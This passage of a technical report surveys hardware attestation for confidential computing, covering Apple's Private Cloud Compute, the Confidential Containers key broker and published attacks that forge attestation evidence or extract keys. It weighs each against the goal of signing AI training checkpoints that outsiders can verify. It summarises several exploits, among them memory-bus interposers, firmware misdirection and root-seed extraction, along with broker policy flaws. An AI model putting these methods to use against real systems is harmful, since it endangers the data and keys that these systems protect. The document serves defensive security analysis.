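Dittmar and colleagues also found that the running service differed from the published source. PCC uses a long-lived token to show that a device is eligible and one-time tokens to authorise individual requests. In the published source, the node checks the signature on the long-lived token, but when they overwrote that signature with zeros, the node still processed the request. They also used the same one-time token two to five times before PCC rejected it. Neither flaw lets an attacker use the service without a valid one-time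 token. They reported their findings to Apple, which clarified its documentation but left the protocol and checks unchanged.

The researchers think that the signature check exists in the software but is switched off. This is plausible because PCC nodes do accept some settings while running. If they are right, checkpoint signing could have the same problem, because a measurement of the code may not show which of its checks are active. The evidence for a signing program should therefore cover its settings as well.

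Apple gives researchers a Virtual Research Environment, which runs slightly modified PCC software on a Mac and lets them debug it. It also pays up to $1 million for reports of flaws that let an attacker remotely run any code with any permissions, and $100,000 for flaws that allow a node to run code its attestation doesn't cover. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used this environment to find a flaw that could give an attacker control over files on a node, for which Apple paid $150,000. A node with this flaw would still have matched the log. The discovery is good evidence that publishing the software works, because an outsider found the flaw in code that most cloud companies would have kept private.

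### Nodes that check other nodes

Apple can spread a request over several nodes, for example when an AI agent uses tools on other machines or a separate worker decodes a video. The user's phone doesn't check every node itself. According to the contents list at ConductAtlas, PCC nodes validate other nodes' attestations "on behalf of a user's device". Apple's Security Guide calls this transitive trust.

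If the phone has accepted node A and A needs help from node B, A checks B's attestation before sending it any data. The phone never sees B's attestation. It relies on A running a logged release whose code includes this check. If that code has a bug, or an attacker takes over A after launch, A could send the data to an unapproved machine without the phone detecting it. The same failure can happen at every node that accepts other nodes.

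Large training runs would need something similar. The 16,000 GPUs that trained Llama 3 405B would fill 2,000 servers at eight GPUs per server. If every server produced new evidence after each of the roughly 460 failures in 54 days of that training, a recipient would have to check 920,000 documents to verify everything, or 4.6 GB if each were the size of a 5 KB Nitro document. With transitive trust, the signing program checks the other servers during the run, and the recipient checks only the signing program's evidence.

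The drawback is that if someone later discovers that a certain processor or firmware version was insecure during the run, the signer's evidence doesn't show which other servers took part. A developer could solve this by archiving all the evidence and including a hash of it in each signed manifest. Most recipients would never open the archive, but an investigator could use it to find the affected servers.

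### Who certifies the node keys

The log works only if the measurements in the evidence are true, and here Apple's control is hardest to get around. Trail of Bits objected in 2024 that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple could, in principle, certify a key that it holds on an ordinary computer, then use that key to sign evidence that names a logged release. Users' devices would accept this evidence, and the log would contain nothing unusual. Mortensen adds that Apple could undermine the system by generating keys badly, for instance by giving every node the same private key.

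For ordinary devices, Apple describes a Silicon Identity Key, which the Secure Enclave generates. Apple collects the public half during manufacture and issues a certificate for it. PCC nodes have to pass further checks before Apple certifies their keys, which derive from a secret unique to each Secure Enclave. (Mortensen refers to the nodes' provisioning identities as DCIKs.)

The checks begin in the factory, where Apple lists each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them. Apple then seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. Apple issues the server a certificate only after these checks, and users' devices will not send data to a server without one.

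Apple also commissions audits of this process and publishes the reports. Apple (2026) describes how it certifies the keys. An offline certificate authority signs the certificates at a ceremony that may cover thousands of nodes and requires people from three separate Apple teams. A toolkit runs five checks on each node and compares the node's running software with the log. A node that fails any of the five checks gets no certificate. The process also includes a check that the authority's security modules have issued no certificates outside a ceremony, which addresses the risk of someone secretly certifying a fake node.

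The auditor concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. An earlier report, Apple (2025), covers the year from July 2024, so there is no gap between the two periods. The 2026 opinion covers only node provisioning. It excludes the integrity of the AI service and the physical security of data centres that Apple rents from other companies. The opinion is addressed to Apple, its business customers and members of its device research programme, and the public may not rely on it.

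These procedures make it much harder to create a forged node secretly, because several teams would have to take part without an observer and an auditor noticing. They don't give users cryptographic proof, so users still have to trust Apple and the people it hired. Someone checking an archived signature would also have to rely on trust, because they couldn't repeat the ceremony and would have only the auditor's report.

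### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run on servers in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the two companies had worked together on Apple's new models and that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, would use NVIDIA GPUs. The servers have Intel processors with TDX, which provides confidential VMs, and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud (2026) describes Titan as part of the hardware root of trust, on which the other security checks depend. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation, which has its own confidential computing features.

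Apple could no longer control the manufacture and intake of every server as it had with its own, so it added a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. Like the software log, the ledger is append-only and cryptographically verifiable. InfoQ (2026) notes that Apple tracks the physical components itself and doesn't rely on Google's own attestation. The ledger helps against an attacker who steals a TDX attestation key from a machine outside the fleet, such as a laboratory server, because even if the key is genuine, the machine isn't in the ledger.

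For components that an attacker could use to extract users' data, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust that belong to independent vendors. Physical attacks that extract attestation keys are a good reason to do this:

accept = (the first vendor's evidence is valid) and (the second vendor's evidence is valid)

An attacker who has stolen an Intel key, for example, must also defeat a second vendor's attestation. The rule also partly answers Trail of Bits' objection, because Apple can't forge all the evidence alone without the attestation keys of Intel, NVIDIA or Google, which it doesn't own. But Apple still decides which software is acceptable and writes the phone software that checks the evidence. If a phone accepts either kind of node for the same request, an attacker can forge whichever is easier.

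Husain and Nguyen point out that the extension also increases the number of vendors, firmware versions and supply chains that users have to trust. The second root makes false evidence harder to produce, but it doesn't remove bugs from the approved software, and a serious bug in any one layer could expose data. In an ordinary confidential VM, the customer tries not to depend on the host's software at all. Apple instead requires everything from the firmware to the application to be trustworthy, partly because of side-channel attacks from outside the VM. It therefore also applies its transparency and staff-access rules to the host. Google Cloud says the two companies developed the host software together and made it open source.

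On these servers, a separate confidential VM with no external inputs holds the attested keys, much as the Secure Enclave protects keys on Apple's own nodes. Another process handles incoming network data, the usual route for an attack, so an attacker who exploits a bug there can't simply copy the keys from memory.

This separation would also suit a checkpoint signer. Training software is large and changes often, while a program that holds a key and signs manifests can be small and stable. If an attacker took over the training software, the key would stay in the other VM, and the attacker could get false checkpoints signed only until someone stopped the run. The signer would still need a way to tell genuine checkpoints from false ones, or it would have the same weakness as the small SGX signer with a malicious caller.

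In June, Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards the complete set of these protections during a summer preview period. In July, MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) reported that Apple devices had begun asking users for permission before sending data to Google Cloud. These requests show that the rollout was under way, but not which protections were active. By early December, there was still no clear public confirmation that the complete set was in place.

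Apple also promised to publish all the software for these servers, update its Security Guide later in the year, and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode. Live access would improve on the virtual environment, which can't reproduce the hardware. The undated contents list at ConductAtlas has no entry for Google Cloud. The latest audit of Apple's provisioning process covers the period through April 2026, before Apple announced the extension.

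## The Confidential Containers key broker

RA-TLS enclaves and Apple's nodes create their own private keys, then use attestation to tell outsiders about them. With Confidential Containers, an open-source project, someone instead creates a secret outside the TEE and stores it with a key broker, a service that sends it to a TEE that passes attestation. AWS KMS does much the same for Nitro enclaves, but Amazon runs KMS, while anyone can run this broker. The broker also accepts evidence from AMD, Intel, Arm and IBM hardware, among others. The secret could be a password, the key to an encrypted dataset, or a key for signing checkpoints, though somebody outside the TEE would have had that signing key first.

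### Trustee and the guest

A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. Data centres often manage containers with Kubernetes, which runs them in small groups called pods. Pods on the same server normally share its operating system kernel, so the server's administrator can see inside them. Confidential Containers uses software called Kata Containers to give each pod its own confidential VM. This VM is called the guest, and the server it runs on is called the host. According to *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026), a post by the cloud provider kvant.cloud, a user can move a pod into a confidential VM by adding one line to the pod's definition.

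The project's attestation software is called Trustee. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* describes it as three services that work with two programs inside the guest.

| Component | Location | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Key Broker Service (KBS) | Trustee | Receives guests' requests and decides which secrets to release |
| Attestation Service | Trustee | Checks the evidence and compares it with reference values |
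| Reference Value Provider Service | Trustee | Stores the reference values and supplies them to the Attestation Service |
| Attestation Agent | Guest | Collects evidence and sends it to the KBS |
| Confidential Data Hub | Guest | Fetches secrets and decrypts them for the containers |

In RFC 9334's terms, the guest is the attester, the Attestation Service is the verifier and the KBS is the relying party. The three follow the background-check pattern.

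### The four messages

The project's specification, *KBS Attestation Protocol*, defines four messages.

| Message | Sender | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Guest | version (of the protocol); tee (the type of hardware, such as "snp" or "tdx"); extra-params (normally empty) |
| Challenge | KBS | nonce; extra-params |
| Attestation | Guest | runtime-data (the nonce and tee-pubkey, a public key); tee-evidence (from the processor and any other devices); init-data (optional, the guest's configuration) |
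| Response | KBS | token (a signed attestation result) |

Along with the challenge, the KBS sends a cookie containing a session identifier, which it later uses to match the evidence to the right nonce. When the guest receives the challenge, it generates a temporary key pair (sk, pk). It then hashes pk together with the nonce n and puts the result in the report data:

runtime-data = (n, pk)

report data = H(runtime-data)

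(The project's type definitions on Docs.rs have the same two fields.) The KBS will later encrypt secrets to pk.

After the fourth message, the guest can request secrets, which the project calls resources. Each has a three-part name made up of a repository, a type and a tag, for example training/signing-key/run-1. If the KBS approves the request, it generates a random key K and sends back

ciphertext = Enc(K, secret), and encrypted_key = Wrap(pk, K)

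The reply also names the encryption algorithms and includes a tag that lets the guest detect tampering. The guest uses sk to recover K, then uses K to decrypt the secret. The guest can request more secrets without repeating attestation until the cookie expires.

The messages travel over HTTPS, but according to the specification that is not enough to keep the secret confidential, so the protocol also encrypts the secret to pk. An attacker who relays a genuine guest's evidence therefore gets only ciphertext, as in Apple's PCC, unless they also extract sk. The guest uses a new key pair for each challenge it answers, which limits how much one stolen key exposes.

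As with replies from AWS KMS, encryption to pk doesn't show the guest who sent the secret, so the guest has to rely on the KBS's HTTPS certificate. The specification doesn't define how the guest learns which certificate to expect, and the Confidential Containers setup example uses a plain HTTP address. If an attacker impersonated the KBS during a training run, the guest might accept a signing key that the attacker knew. A training program should therefore compare the public half of any key it receives with a value in its measured configuration.

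*Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms in Arm CCA* models the layer beneath the broker: how Arm's and Intel's hardware for confidential VMs is provisioned, starts up and produces evidence. Trustee accepts evidence from both, but a proof about the evidence doesn't cover the KBS's nonces, cookies and tokens. A formal analysis of the four messages would be worthwhile, since this kind of analysis exposed the relay attacks on TLS designs whose evidence also contained a nonce and a public key.

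### Reference values and release policies

A request for a secret goes through these steps:

1. A module for the guest's type of hardware checks the signature on the evidence and extracts the measurements and other claims.
2. The attestation policy compares the claims with the reference values and gives each device a status: affirming, warning, contraindicated or none.
3. The resource policy takes this result and the name of the secret, and allows or refuses the request.

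The Attestation Service performs the first two steps, and the KBS performs the third. Whoever runs Trustee can rewrite both policies. The attestation policy usually depends on how the guest boots, so most users can keep the default and supply only the reference values. The resource policy depends on the secret.

Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* places these services within the RATS model. The Reference Value Provider Service generally expects values in signed messages, for instance from the system that built the software. An administrator can also enter values with a command-line tool, using a simple unsigned format that is enabled by default, or put them in a Kubernetes configuration file. Values supplied in either of these ways are only as trustworthy as the administrator.

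Confidential Containers explains that Trustee's default resource policy accepts any real TEE and refuses only the sample evidence that developers use for testing, so it "makes no guarantees about the TCB". An attacker could write a program that publishes every secret it receives, run it in a genuine confidential VM, and pass. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, a guide to version 0.21.0, says Trustee by default denies requests from clients that have not presented valid TEE evidence, which may sound stricter than it is. A safer policy refuses every request unless the status is affirming. Trustee's client includes this policy as a ready-made option, and Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure* offers a choice between Permissive and Restricted profiles.

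Even an affirming status may not identify the training program. The reference values typically cover the hardware platform and the guest's boot process, but not the container, which the guest downloads later. Confidential Containers addresses this with init-data, a configuration file that the host supplies at startup and whose hash appears in the evidence. The file can contain a policy that makes the guest refuse to start any container without a valid signature from a listed signer. A resource policy for a signing key should therefore check the init-data as well as the status. This approach still has the weakness of MRSIGNER in SGX, because whoever signs the approved containers could sign another one that copies out the key.

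Init-data can also restrict the host's requests to the guest. The host starts and manages containers through a program in the guest called the Kata agent. One of the agent's functions, ExecProcessRequest, runs any command inside a container, so an administrator could use it to read a signing key from memory. kvant.cloud recommends blocking it, along with functions that read a container's output or attach the host's storage. It also warns about SetPolicyRequest, which a host could use to relax the agent's policy before calling a blocked function. If an administrator edits the init-data to allow these functions, its hash changes, and the key broker won't release the secret if its own policy checks the hash.

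These protections depend on who can change Trustee's policies. OSV's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025) describes a flaw in versions before 0.15.0, in which the KBS did not check whether someone submitting a new attestation policy had the administrator's key. Any client could replace the policy with one that approved every guest, and a resource policy that relied on that approval would then have released the secrets. Policies are also easy to get wrong. One example in the documentation is described as restricting requests by repository, but the code tests the second part of the resource's name, which is the type.

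### One signing key for every node

Suppose a developer stores a checkpoint-signing key in Trustee and writes this resource policy:

release = (the processor's status is affirming) and (every GPU's status is affirming) and (the init-data hash is the approved one) and (the name is training/signing-key/run-1)

The policy doesn't refer to any particular machine, so every server in the training run can get the same private key. In a run the size of Llama 3 405B's, that would be 2,000 servers. This is convenient because recipients can check every checkpoint with one public key, and a server that restarts can fetch the private key again.

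However, a signature no longer identifies the machine that made it. If the developer later finds that one server was compromised, nobody can tell its signatures from those of the other 1,999, and every checkpoint from the run becomes suspect. The developer could reduce this problem by giving each guest its own identifier in the init-data and storing a different key for each, or by letting only one guest sign.

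A copy of the key also exists outside the TEE. By default, the KBS stores secrets as files on its local disk. It can instead use a hardware security module, which can normally use a key without revealing it. In the design that Confidential Containers describes, however, the module stores the secret as generic data and the KBS reads it out in plaintext, so the module gives less protection than it could. Ecosyste.ms lists a change in version 0.13.0 that replaced this storage option with a separate plugin. Trustee can also fetch secrets from services such as Azure Key Vault, which means also trusting the administrators of those services.

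The broker's operator can give the signing key to anyone. Whoever holds the administrator's key can change the policies and reference values, and with the default storage an operator can copy the file that contains the signing key. If the operator then signs a false checkpoint on a laptop, the signature looks exactly like one from the training run.

A brokered signing key is not attestation-bound when it arrives, because the evidence contains only pk, the temporary key for the delivery. The guest could request new evidence with the signing key's hash in the report data. This would show that approved software had the key, but someone else could still have a copy. A brokered key, like a signing key created in AWS KMS, therefore suits a company protecting its own checkpoints better than it suits recipients who don't trust the company.

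*C8s* (2026), a related design for Kubernetes, stores the secret in a separate service run by the customer instead of giving it to the broker. The broker checks the pod's evidence and whether the customer has authorised that secret for the pod's measurement, then forwards the evidence and the pod's public key to the customer's service. That service checks the evidence independently, encrypts the secret to the pod's key, and returns the ciphertext through the broker. An attacker who takes over the broker therefore can't read the secret. But the customer still has a copy, and for checkpoints the customer would normally be the developer whom the recipient is trying to check.

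### Certifying a key made in the guest

A broker could instead act as a certificate authority. The guest would generate its own signing key pair and bind the public key to its evidence, as an RA-TLS enclave does. If the evidence passed verification, the broker would issue a certificate for the public key, and the private key would never leave the guest.

| | The broker supplies the key | The guest makes the key and the broker certifies it |
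|---|---|---|
| Who has the private key | The broker and every approved guest | One guest |
| How a dishonest operator could forge a checkpoint | Sign it with the stored key | Certify a key of the operator's own and sign with that |
| Trace of the forgery | None in the signature | A false certificate |
| After a restart | The guest fetches the same key | The guest makes a new key and needs a new certificate |

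The false certificate matters because investigators could look for it. If the broker had to publish each certificate with the hardware evidence behind it, the operator would also need to forge that evidence.

Trustee's attestation token comes close to such a certificate. The broker signs the token, which the specification allows to include the guest's public key, the hardware's status, the time of issue and an expiry time. The guest can present the token to other services, as in the passport pattern. According to Confidential Containers, the token also contains the raw evidence, so a recipient could check the hardware's signature without relying on the broker's verdict.

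The token wasn't designed for archived signatures, though. Its public key is a temporary one, used for receiving secrets. The times in the specification's example are eight hours apart, and Red Hat's *3.4. kbs-config config map の作成*, a configuration guide in Japanese, sets the lifetime to five minutes. A checkpoint's recipient would need independent evidence that the signature was made during the token's lifetime. The token also contains the key for checking its own signature, so the recipient must already know which key to trust, as with a self-signed certificate.

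In 2024, Trustee's maintainers discussed issuing certificates. In *Extend KBS to provide the resources required to create an encrypted overlay*, the contributor Claudio Carvalho (cclaudio, 2024) proposed a plugin for Nebula, software that encrypts traffic between machines on a private network. Each machine needs a Nebula certificate, and the plugin would issue one to each attested pod. Ding Ma, one of the protocol's developers, saw a broader need for Trustee to return a certificate after attestation. A guest could also use that certificate to identify itself when it requests resources.

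In the first version of the plugin (cclaudio, 2024), the broker created the key pair, signed the certificate, and sent the certificate and private key to the guest. A second contributor's plugin, for secure connections between a pod and its owner, also created the keys in the broker and saved them to the broker's disk. Nebula does not require this. Nebula's *Sign certificates with public keys* explains how to create the pair on the device and send only the public key to the certificate authority, and it recommends against copying the private key to any other device.

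Carvalho closed his first version in October 2024 in favour of a redesigned one, and Trustee's release notes list a Nebula certificate plugin. Support inside the guest has been slower. In January 2026 another of the protocol's developers, Tobin Feldman-Fitzthum, posting as fitzthum (2026), proposed letting guest programs choose which Trustee plugin to call. Under his change, the Confidential Data Hub, which containers usually go through, could still fetch only stored resources. The change was still unmerged in May. A developer who wanted Trustee to certify checkpoint-signing keys would probably have to write both a plugin and the guest code to call it.

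Other projects that issue certificates to attested pods may be closer. Contrast, the Edgeless Systems product affected by the relay findings, has a service called the Coordinator that checks each pod's evidence. Edgeless Systems says the Coordinator compares the init-data hash with a list of permitted values before issuing a certificate. C8s also issues certificates, and its pods already have a public key bound to their attestation reports.

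### GPU evidence

On a training server, the guest collects the GPU evidence first and puts a hash of it in the report data of the processor's evidence:

GPU evidence → hash → processor's report data → processor's signature

Someone who intercepts the message can't remove the GPU evidence or substitute another machine's, because the hash would no longer match. The KBS then separates the evidence again, and the Attestation Service gives each device its own status in the token. The guest's software chooses which evidence to include, so the verifier still relies on the measured guest to query the GPUs it actually uses.

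A server with eight GPUs and one primary processor entry would have nine attestation statuses. The sample policies from Confidential Containers check only the processor's status, called cpu0. A developer who copied one could release a signing key to a server whose GPUs had failed attestation. NVIDIA says attestation should cover both the processor and the GPU before Trustee releases any secret, but leaves production deployment to the Confidential Containers project.

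According to a draft guide from NVIDIA, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service for evaluation by default. The result therefore depends partly on an online service, as it did with Intel's EPID, so the developer should save the service's response along with the evidence. NVIDIA also warns in the draft that guests with many GPUs can produce tokens too large for HTTP headers, and recommends turning off the detailed version of the token. A developer who does this should store the evidence separately, because the shorter token may omit what a later recipient needs.

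Companies already sell this arrangement for production use. Red Hat offers full support for confidential containers with GPUs on customers' own servers, including NVIDIA's DGX B200 with several GPUs in a single Intel TDX machine. In a larger training run, with a guest on each server, a broker would be a convenient place to check and archive all the evidence.

### Where the broker runs

If Trustee runs on an ordinary server, the server's administrator can copy the secrets or change the program that checks the evidence. Confidential Containers says Trustee needs a trusted environment, such as a local server, a trusted third party or another TEE. If the operator installs Trustee on Kubernetes, the whole cluster must be trustworthy. The project is developing official support for running Trustee inside Confidential Containers.

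kvant.cloud's answer in 2026 was to run Trustee on IBM LinuxONE servers inside Secure Execution, IBM's form of confidential VM. The guests' init-data contains Trustee's address and certificate, so an administrator who redirects a guest to a different broker changes the evidence. Trustee then sees an unapproved configuration and refuses to release the secrets. The company describes the result as "close to unbreakable", which is a strong claim from the provider offering the service.

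Secure Execution protects Trustee's memory from the people who run the server, but someone with the Trustee administrator's key can still send a new resource policy, and Trustee will apply it from inside the TEE. To prevent this, Trustee's measured software would need to fix the policy for a particular signing key and refuse later changes. It would also need to generate the signing key inside the TEE, because anyone who uploaded the key could have kept a copy.

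Someone also has to verify the TEE that protects the broker. A customer could check Trustee's evidence before uploading a secret, but someone who receives a checkpoint much later would need a saved copy of that evidence, including the policy in force when the broker released the key. The version of Trustee can also be uncertain. NVIDIA notes that the installation file for version 0.21.0 downloads the latest builds of all three services, so two operators who follow the same instructions on different days may run different software. NVIDIA lists exact hashes that operators can use instead, and a developer who wanted outsiders to trust the broker would need to record the hashes it used.

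## When the hardware's own attestation key is stolen

Every design so far assumes that an attacker cannot produce false evidence. Someone who holds a platform's attestation key can sign evidence containing any measurement and any public key, and a TLS client, a key broker or the recipient of a checkpoint will accept it. Since 2018, researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors, or made genuine processors sign false statements.

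### Foreshadow

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) broke SGX on two generations of Intel Core processors, Skylake and Kaby Lake, using only software. The attack exploits speculative execution, in which a processor executes instructions before it knows whether they are needed. If they are not, it discards the results but leaves traces in its cache. The attack could read an enclave's entire memory, even if the enclave's code had no flaws. The researchers extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave and used it to convince a remote party that their code, running outside SGX, was a genuine enclave.

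Because EPID is anonymous, verifiers couldn't single out the compromised machine, so one stolen key cast doubt on every SGX machine. Intel responded with an update that clears the relevant cache when an enclave exits. According to Anjuna, the update raised the security version number, and Intel's attestation service stopped accepting the old EPID group. CERT Coordination Center's *Intel processors are vulnerable to a speculative execution side-channel attack* (2018) also advised users to consider replacing their SGX keys, since an attacker might already have copied them.

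### Attacks on the memory bus

The attacks of 2024 and 2025 target the connection between the processor and its memory modules. Server TEEs encrypt data before it leaves the processor, using a key K and the data's address:

ciphertext = Enc(K, address, data)

The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. SGX on personal computers had avoided this by adding a value that changed with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that the weaker method let Intel increase protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. With this method, an attacker who can watch the memory traffic can recognise repeated values, and one who can alter it can put old ciphertext back.

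In December 2024, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues published BadRAM, an attack that needed about $10 of equipment. They changed the size recorded on a memory module's configuration chip, so that the processor used two addresses for the same piece of memory. SecurityWeek reported that this fully compromised SEV-SNP's attestation. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors as affected, and notes that software access can be enough if the module doesn't follow the standard. AMD released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses, and a flag in the attestation evidence now shows verifiers whether the check succeeded. Wilke (2025) found that Intel's SGX and TDX already had a similar check at startup.

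Battering RAM gets past those checks. De Meulemeester and colleagues built a $50 interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. It behaves normally during startup and begins redirecting addresses later, according to their website about the attack, quoted in The Hacker News (2025). The attack works on systems with DDR4, the older of the two current kinds of server memory. Intel (2025) confirms that the attack gives an attacker read and write access to SGX memory and can expose attestation keys. Keysight (2025) reports that it produced false SEV-SNP evidence on AMD machines.

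WireTap, published at about the same time, is a passive attack. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue built its interposer from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They used it to extract the attestation key from a third-generation Intel Xeon server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 article by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the time needed at under 45 minutes. The researchers then used forged evidence to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and the network sent them its secret seed. A key broker could likewise accept forged evidence and send a checkpoint-signing key to an ordinary computer.

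In October 2025, most of the same team extended WireTap to DDR5 memory with TEE.fail. Their equipment again cost less than $1,000, compared with the around $170,000 estimated in earlier work. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the attestation key, from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign SGX or TDX evidence for any program. According to the Ritual engineer's article, this attack takes about 15 minutes.

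They also presented NVIDIA evidence from another computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running GPU workloads without TEE protection. This matters for training because Confidential Containers ties GPU evidence to a server by putting a hash of that evidence in the processor's report data. An attacker who can forge the processor's evidence can also forge that link.

On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team took a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. A Zen 5 feature hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide traffic on the memory bus.

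### Forging AMD evidence with software

Guards and locked doors offer some protection against interposers, but not against three attacks from 2026 that need only control of the host's software and firmware.

Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, altered the startup firmware, which SEV-SNP already treats as untrusted. The altered firmware misdirects data inside the processor, so AMD's security processor fails to set up the table that protects each VM's memory. The attacker can then read and change a confidential VM's memory and forge its attestation evidence. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BreakFAST*, tricked the security processor into changing protected settings and forged evidence on Zen 4 and Zen 5 machines with a 100 percent success rate. Neither attack requires a stolen attestation key, because the genuine security processor signs the false evidence.

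Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, went further and extracted the secret from which AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, code-named Milan, derive their attestation keys. AMD ties each key to the firmware version through a chain of hashes. In simplified form, for one layer of firmware:

T(255) = root seed, and T(i − 1) = H(T(i))

Firmware with security version v receives a value derived from T(v). Anyone with T(5) can compute T(4), but not the reverse, so an attacker who breaks version 4 can't sign evidence as version 5. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, then recovered the root seed, which let them sign as any version.

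AMD told the researchers that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack begins with a vulnerability that was already public. That reply doesn't address the forged evidence, which can name the newest firmware, so requiring an update no longer keeps the attacker out. A cautious verifier would have to reject Milan processors altogether, or accept only individual chips whose history it trusts.

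### What the manufacturers will repair

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Foreshadow | Software on the machine | Intel updated the processors and replaced keys |
| BadRAM | A memory module, or in some cases only software | AMD issued a CVE and new firmware |
| Battering RAM | The memory slots | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
| WireTap | The memory slots | Intel called it out of scope and planned no CVE |
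| TEE.fail | The memory slots | Intel and AMD called it out of scope |
| Fabricked | The host's software and firmware | AMD issued a CVE and began releasing fixes |
| BreakFAST | The hypervisor | AMD accepted it as in scope and issued two CVEs |
| Root seed extraction on Milan | The host's software and firmware | AMD saw no need for further action |

The companies had already stated their position on physical attacks. Intel points to a 2021 publication in which it said that its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when the attacker has physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), on TEE.fail, and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), on Battering RAM, both refer to the threat model in AMD's technical paper on SEV-SNP.

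AMD doesn't apply this rule strictly. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025. AMD probably made this exception because firmware could fix the flaw. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how current processors encrypt memory, so those processors will always have the weakness behind WireTap and TEE.fail.

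Intel suggests an integrity mode for additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses, as Battering RAM does. The mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but Battering RAM affected the third generation. Intel doesn't offer it as a defence against attackers who only eavesdrop.

Both manufacturers therefore leave physical security to whoever houses the machine. Chuang and colleagues object that many projects use TEEs to avoid trusting that party. The same objection applies when an AI company trains models in its own data centre and wants sceptical outsiders to believe its checkpoint signatures.

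### Three different losses

The damage from an attack depends on whether the attacker gets the platform's attestation key, the application's private key sk, or other contents of the TEE's memory.

A thief who has the hardware's attestation key can forge evidence that names the approved training program and contains a public key the thief generated on a laptop. The thief can then sign any file as a checkpoint with the matching private key, even if the environment described in the evidence never existed.

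The manufacturer can revoke the stolen key, and verifiers with a current revocation list will then reject its evidence. Intel's ECDSA scheme allows a single machine's key to be revoked, which EPID's anonymity made impractical. But someone must first discover the theft. Van Bulck and colleagues warned that Foreshadow was unlikely to leave traces in ordinary logs, and an attacker who bought a server to extract its key has no reason to report the theft. A firmware update can fix a software flaw and give the machine a new attestation key, but someone with an interposer can repeat the attack on the updated machine.

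A firmware fix repairs more when an attacker has made genuine hardware sign false evidence, as in BadRAM or BreakFAST, than when an attacker has stolen the key. The attacker has no copy of the key, so verifiers can require the fixed version or, for BadRAM, the new flag. They still can't trust evidence the machine signed before the fix.

A thief who has the bound key sk can use it on any computer. The thief can't change the measurement but doesn't need to, because the evidence is genuine and already names the right program. Chuang and colleagues took an application's signing key of this kind from OpenSSL. A checkpoint signer running the same code on the same kind of machine would have been vulnerable.

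Manufacturers don't keep lists of stolen application keys, so the developer would have to publish one. Revoking the machine's attestation key would also make verifiers reject sk, but they would then reject every other key from that machine too, including those that signed honest checkpoints. Updating the firmware has no effect on a copied sk, so the program has to generate a new key afterward, and recipients have to learn that they should no longer accept the old one.

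Sharing keys between machines makes this loss worse. Secret Network gives all its validators, the machines that process its transactions, the same master key. Chuang and colleagues obtained that key by extracting one node's private key from its enclave, without using the attestation key. If a key broker gave one signing key to 2,000 training servers, an attacker would need to break only one of them to get it.

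Neither revocation nor an update can recall a dataset or a set of weights that someone has already copied from memory. An update does prevent further leaks through the same flaw, and the owner can replace any passwords or encryption keys that were in memory.

For checkpoints, an attacker who can write to memory is more dangerous than one who can only read it. Battering RAM on SGX and Fabricked on SEV-SNP both allow writing. An attacker could change the weights just before the signing program hashes them, producing a false checkpoint with a genuine signature and attestation evidence. Because no key would have leaked, only the machine itself could be revoked.

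### TEE Anchor

An interposer is useful only to someone with physical access to the machine, but ordinary evidence doesn't show where the machine is. The Ritual engineer's article gives the example of Google Cloud's TDX machines. Google publishes their firmware, so someone could run it on a server in a basement and produce evidence that looks the same as Google's.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that the organisation in charge of a machine should sign a certificate for it. The certificate names the processor's chip ID, a unique identifier that already appears in the evidence or in the manufacturer's certificates. It works in two phases. To register a machine, the organisation:

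1. checks the manufacturer's certificate or the machine's evidence against the manufacturer's root key;
2. reads the chip ID from it;
3. puts the chip ID and the type of TEE in a certificate, signs it with a key that chains to the organisation's own root, and publishes it.

A verifier later checks the hardware evidence as usual, then checks the organisation's certificate and compares the two IDs:

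accept = (the evidence is valid) and (the certificate is valid) and (chip ID in the evidence = chip ID in the certificate)

Suppose an attacker extracts the attestation key from a server they keep at home. The manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the server's chip ID, so any evidence forged with it carries the wrong ID, and copying the organisation's public certificate doesn't help. Sakurai certifies the chip ID instead of the attestation key because the key changes with each security update. The organisation can also revoke its own certificate as soon as it sells a machine or suspects a compromise, without waiting for the manufacturer.

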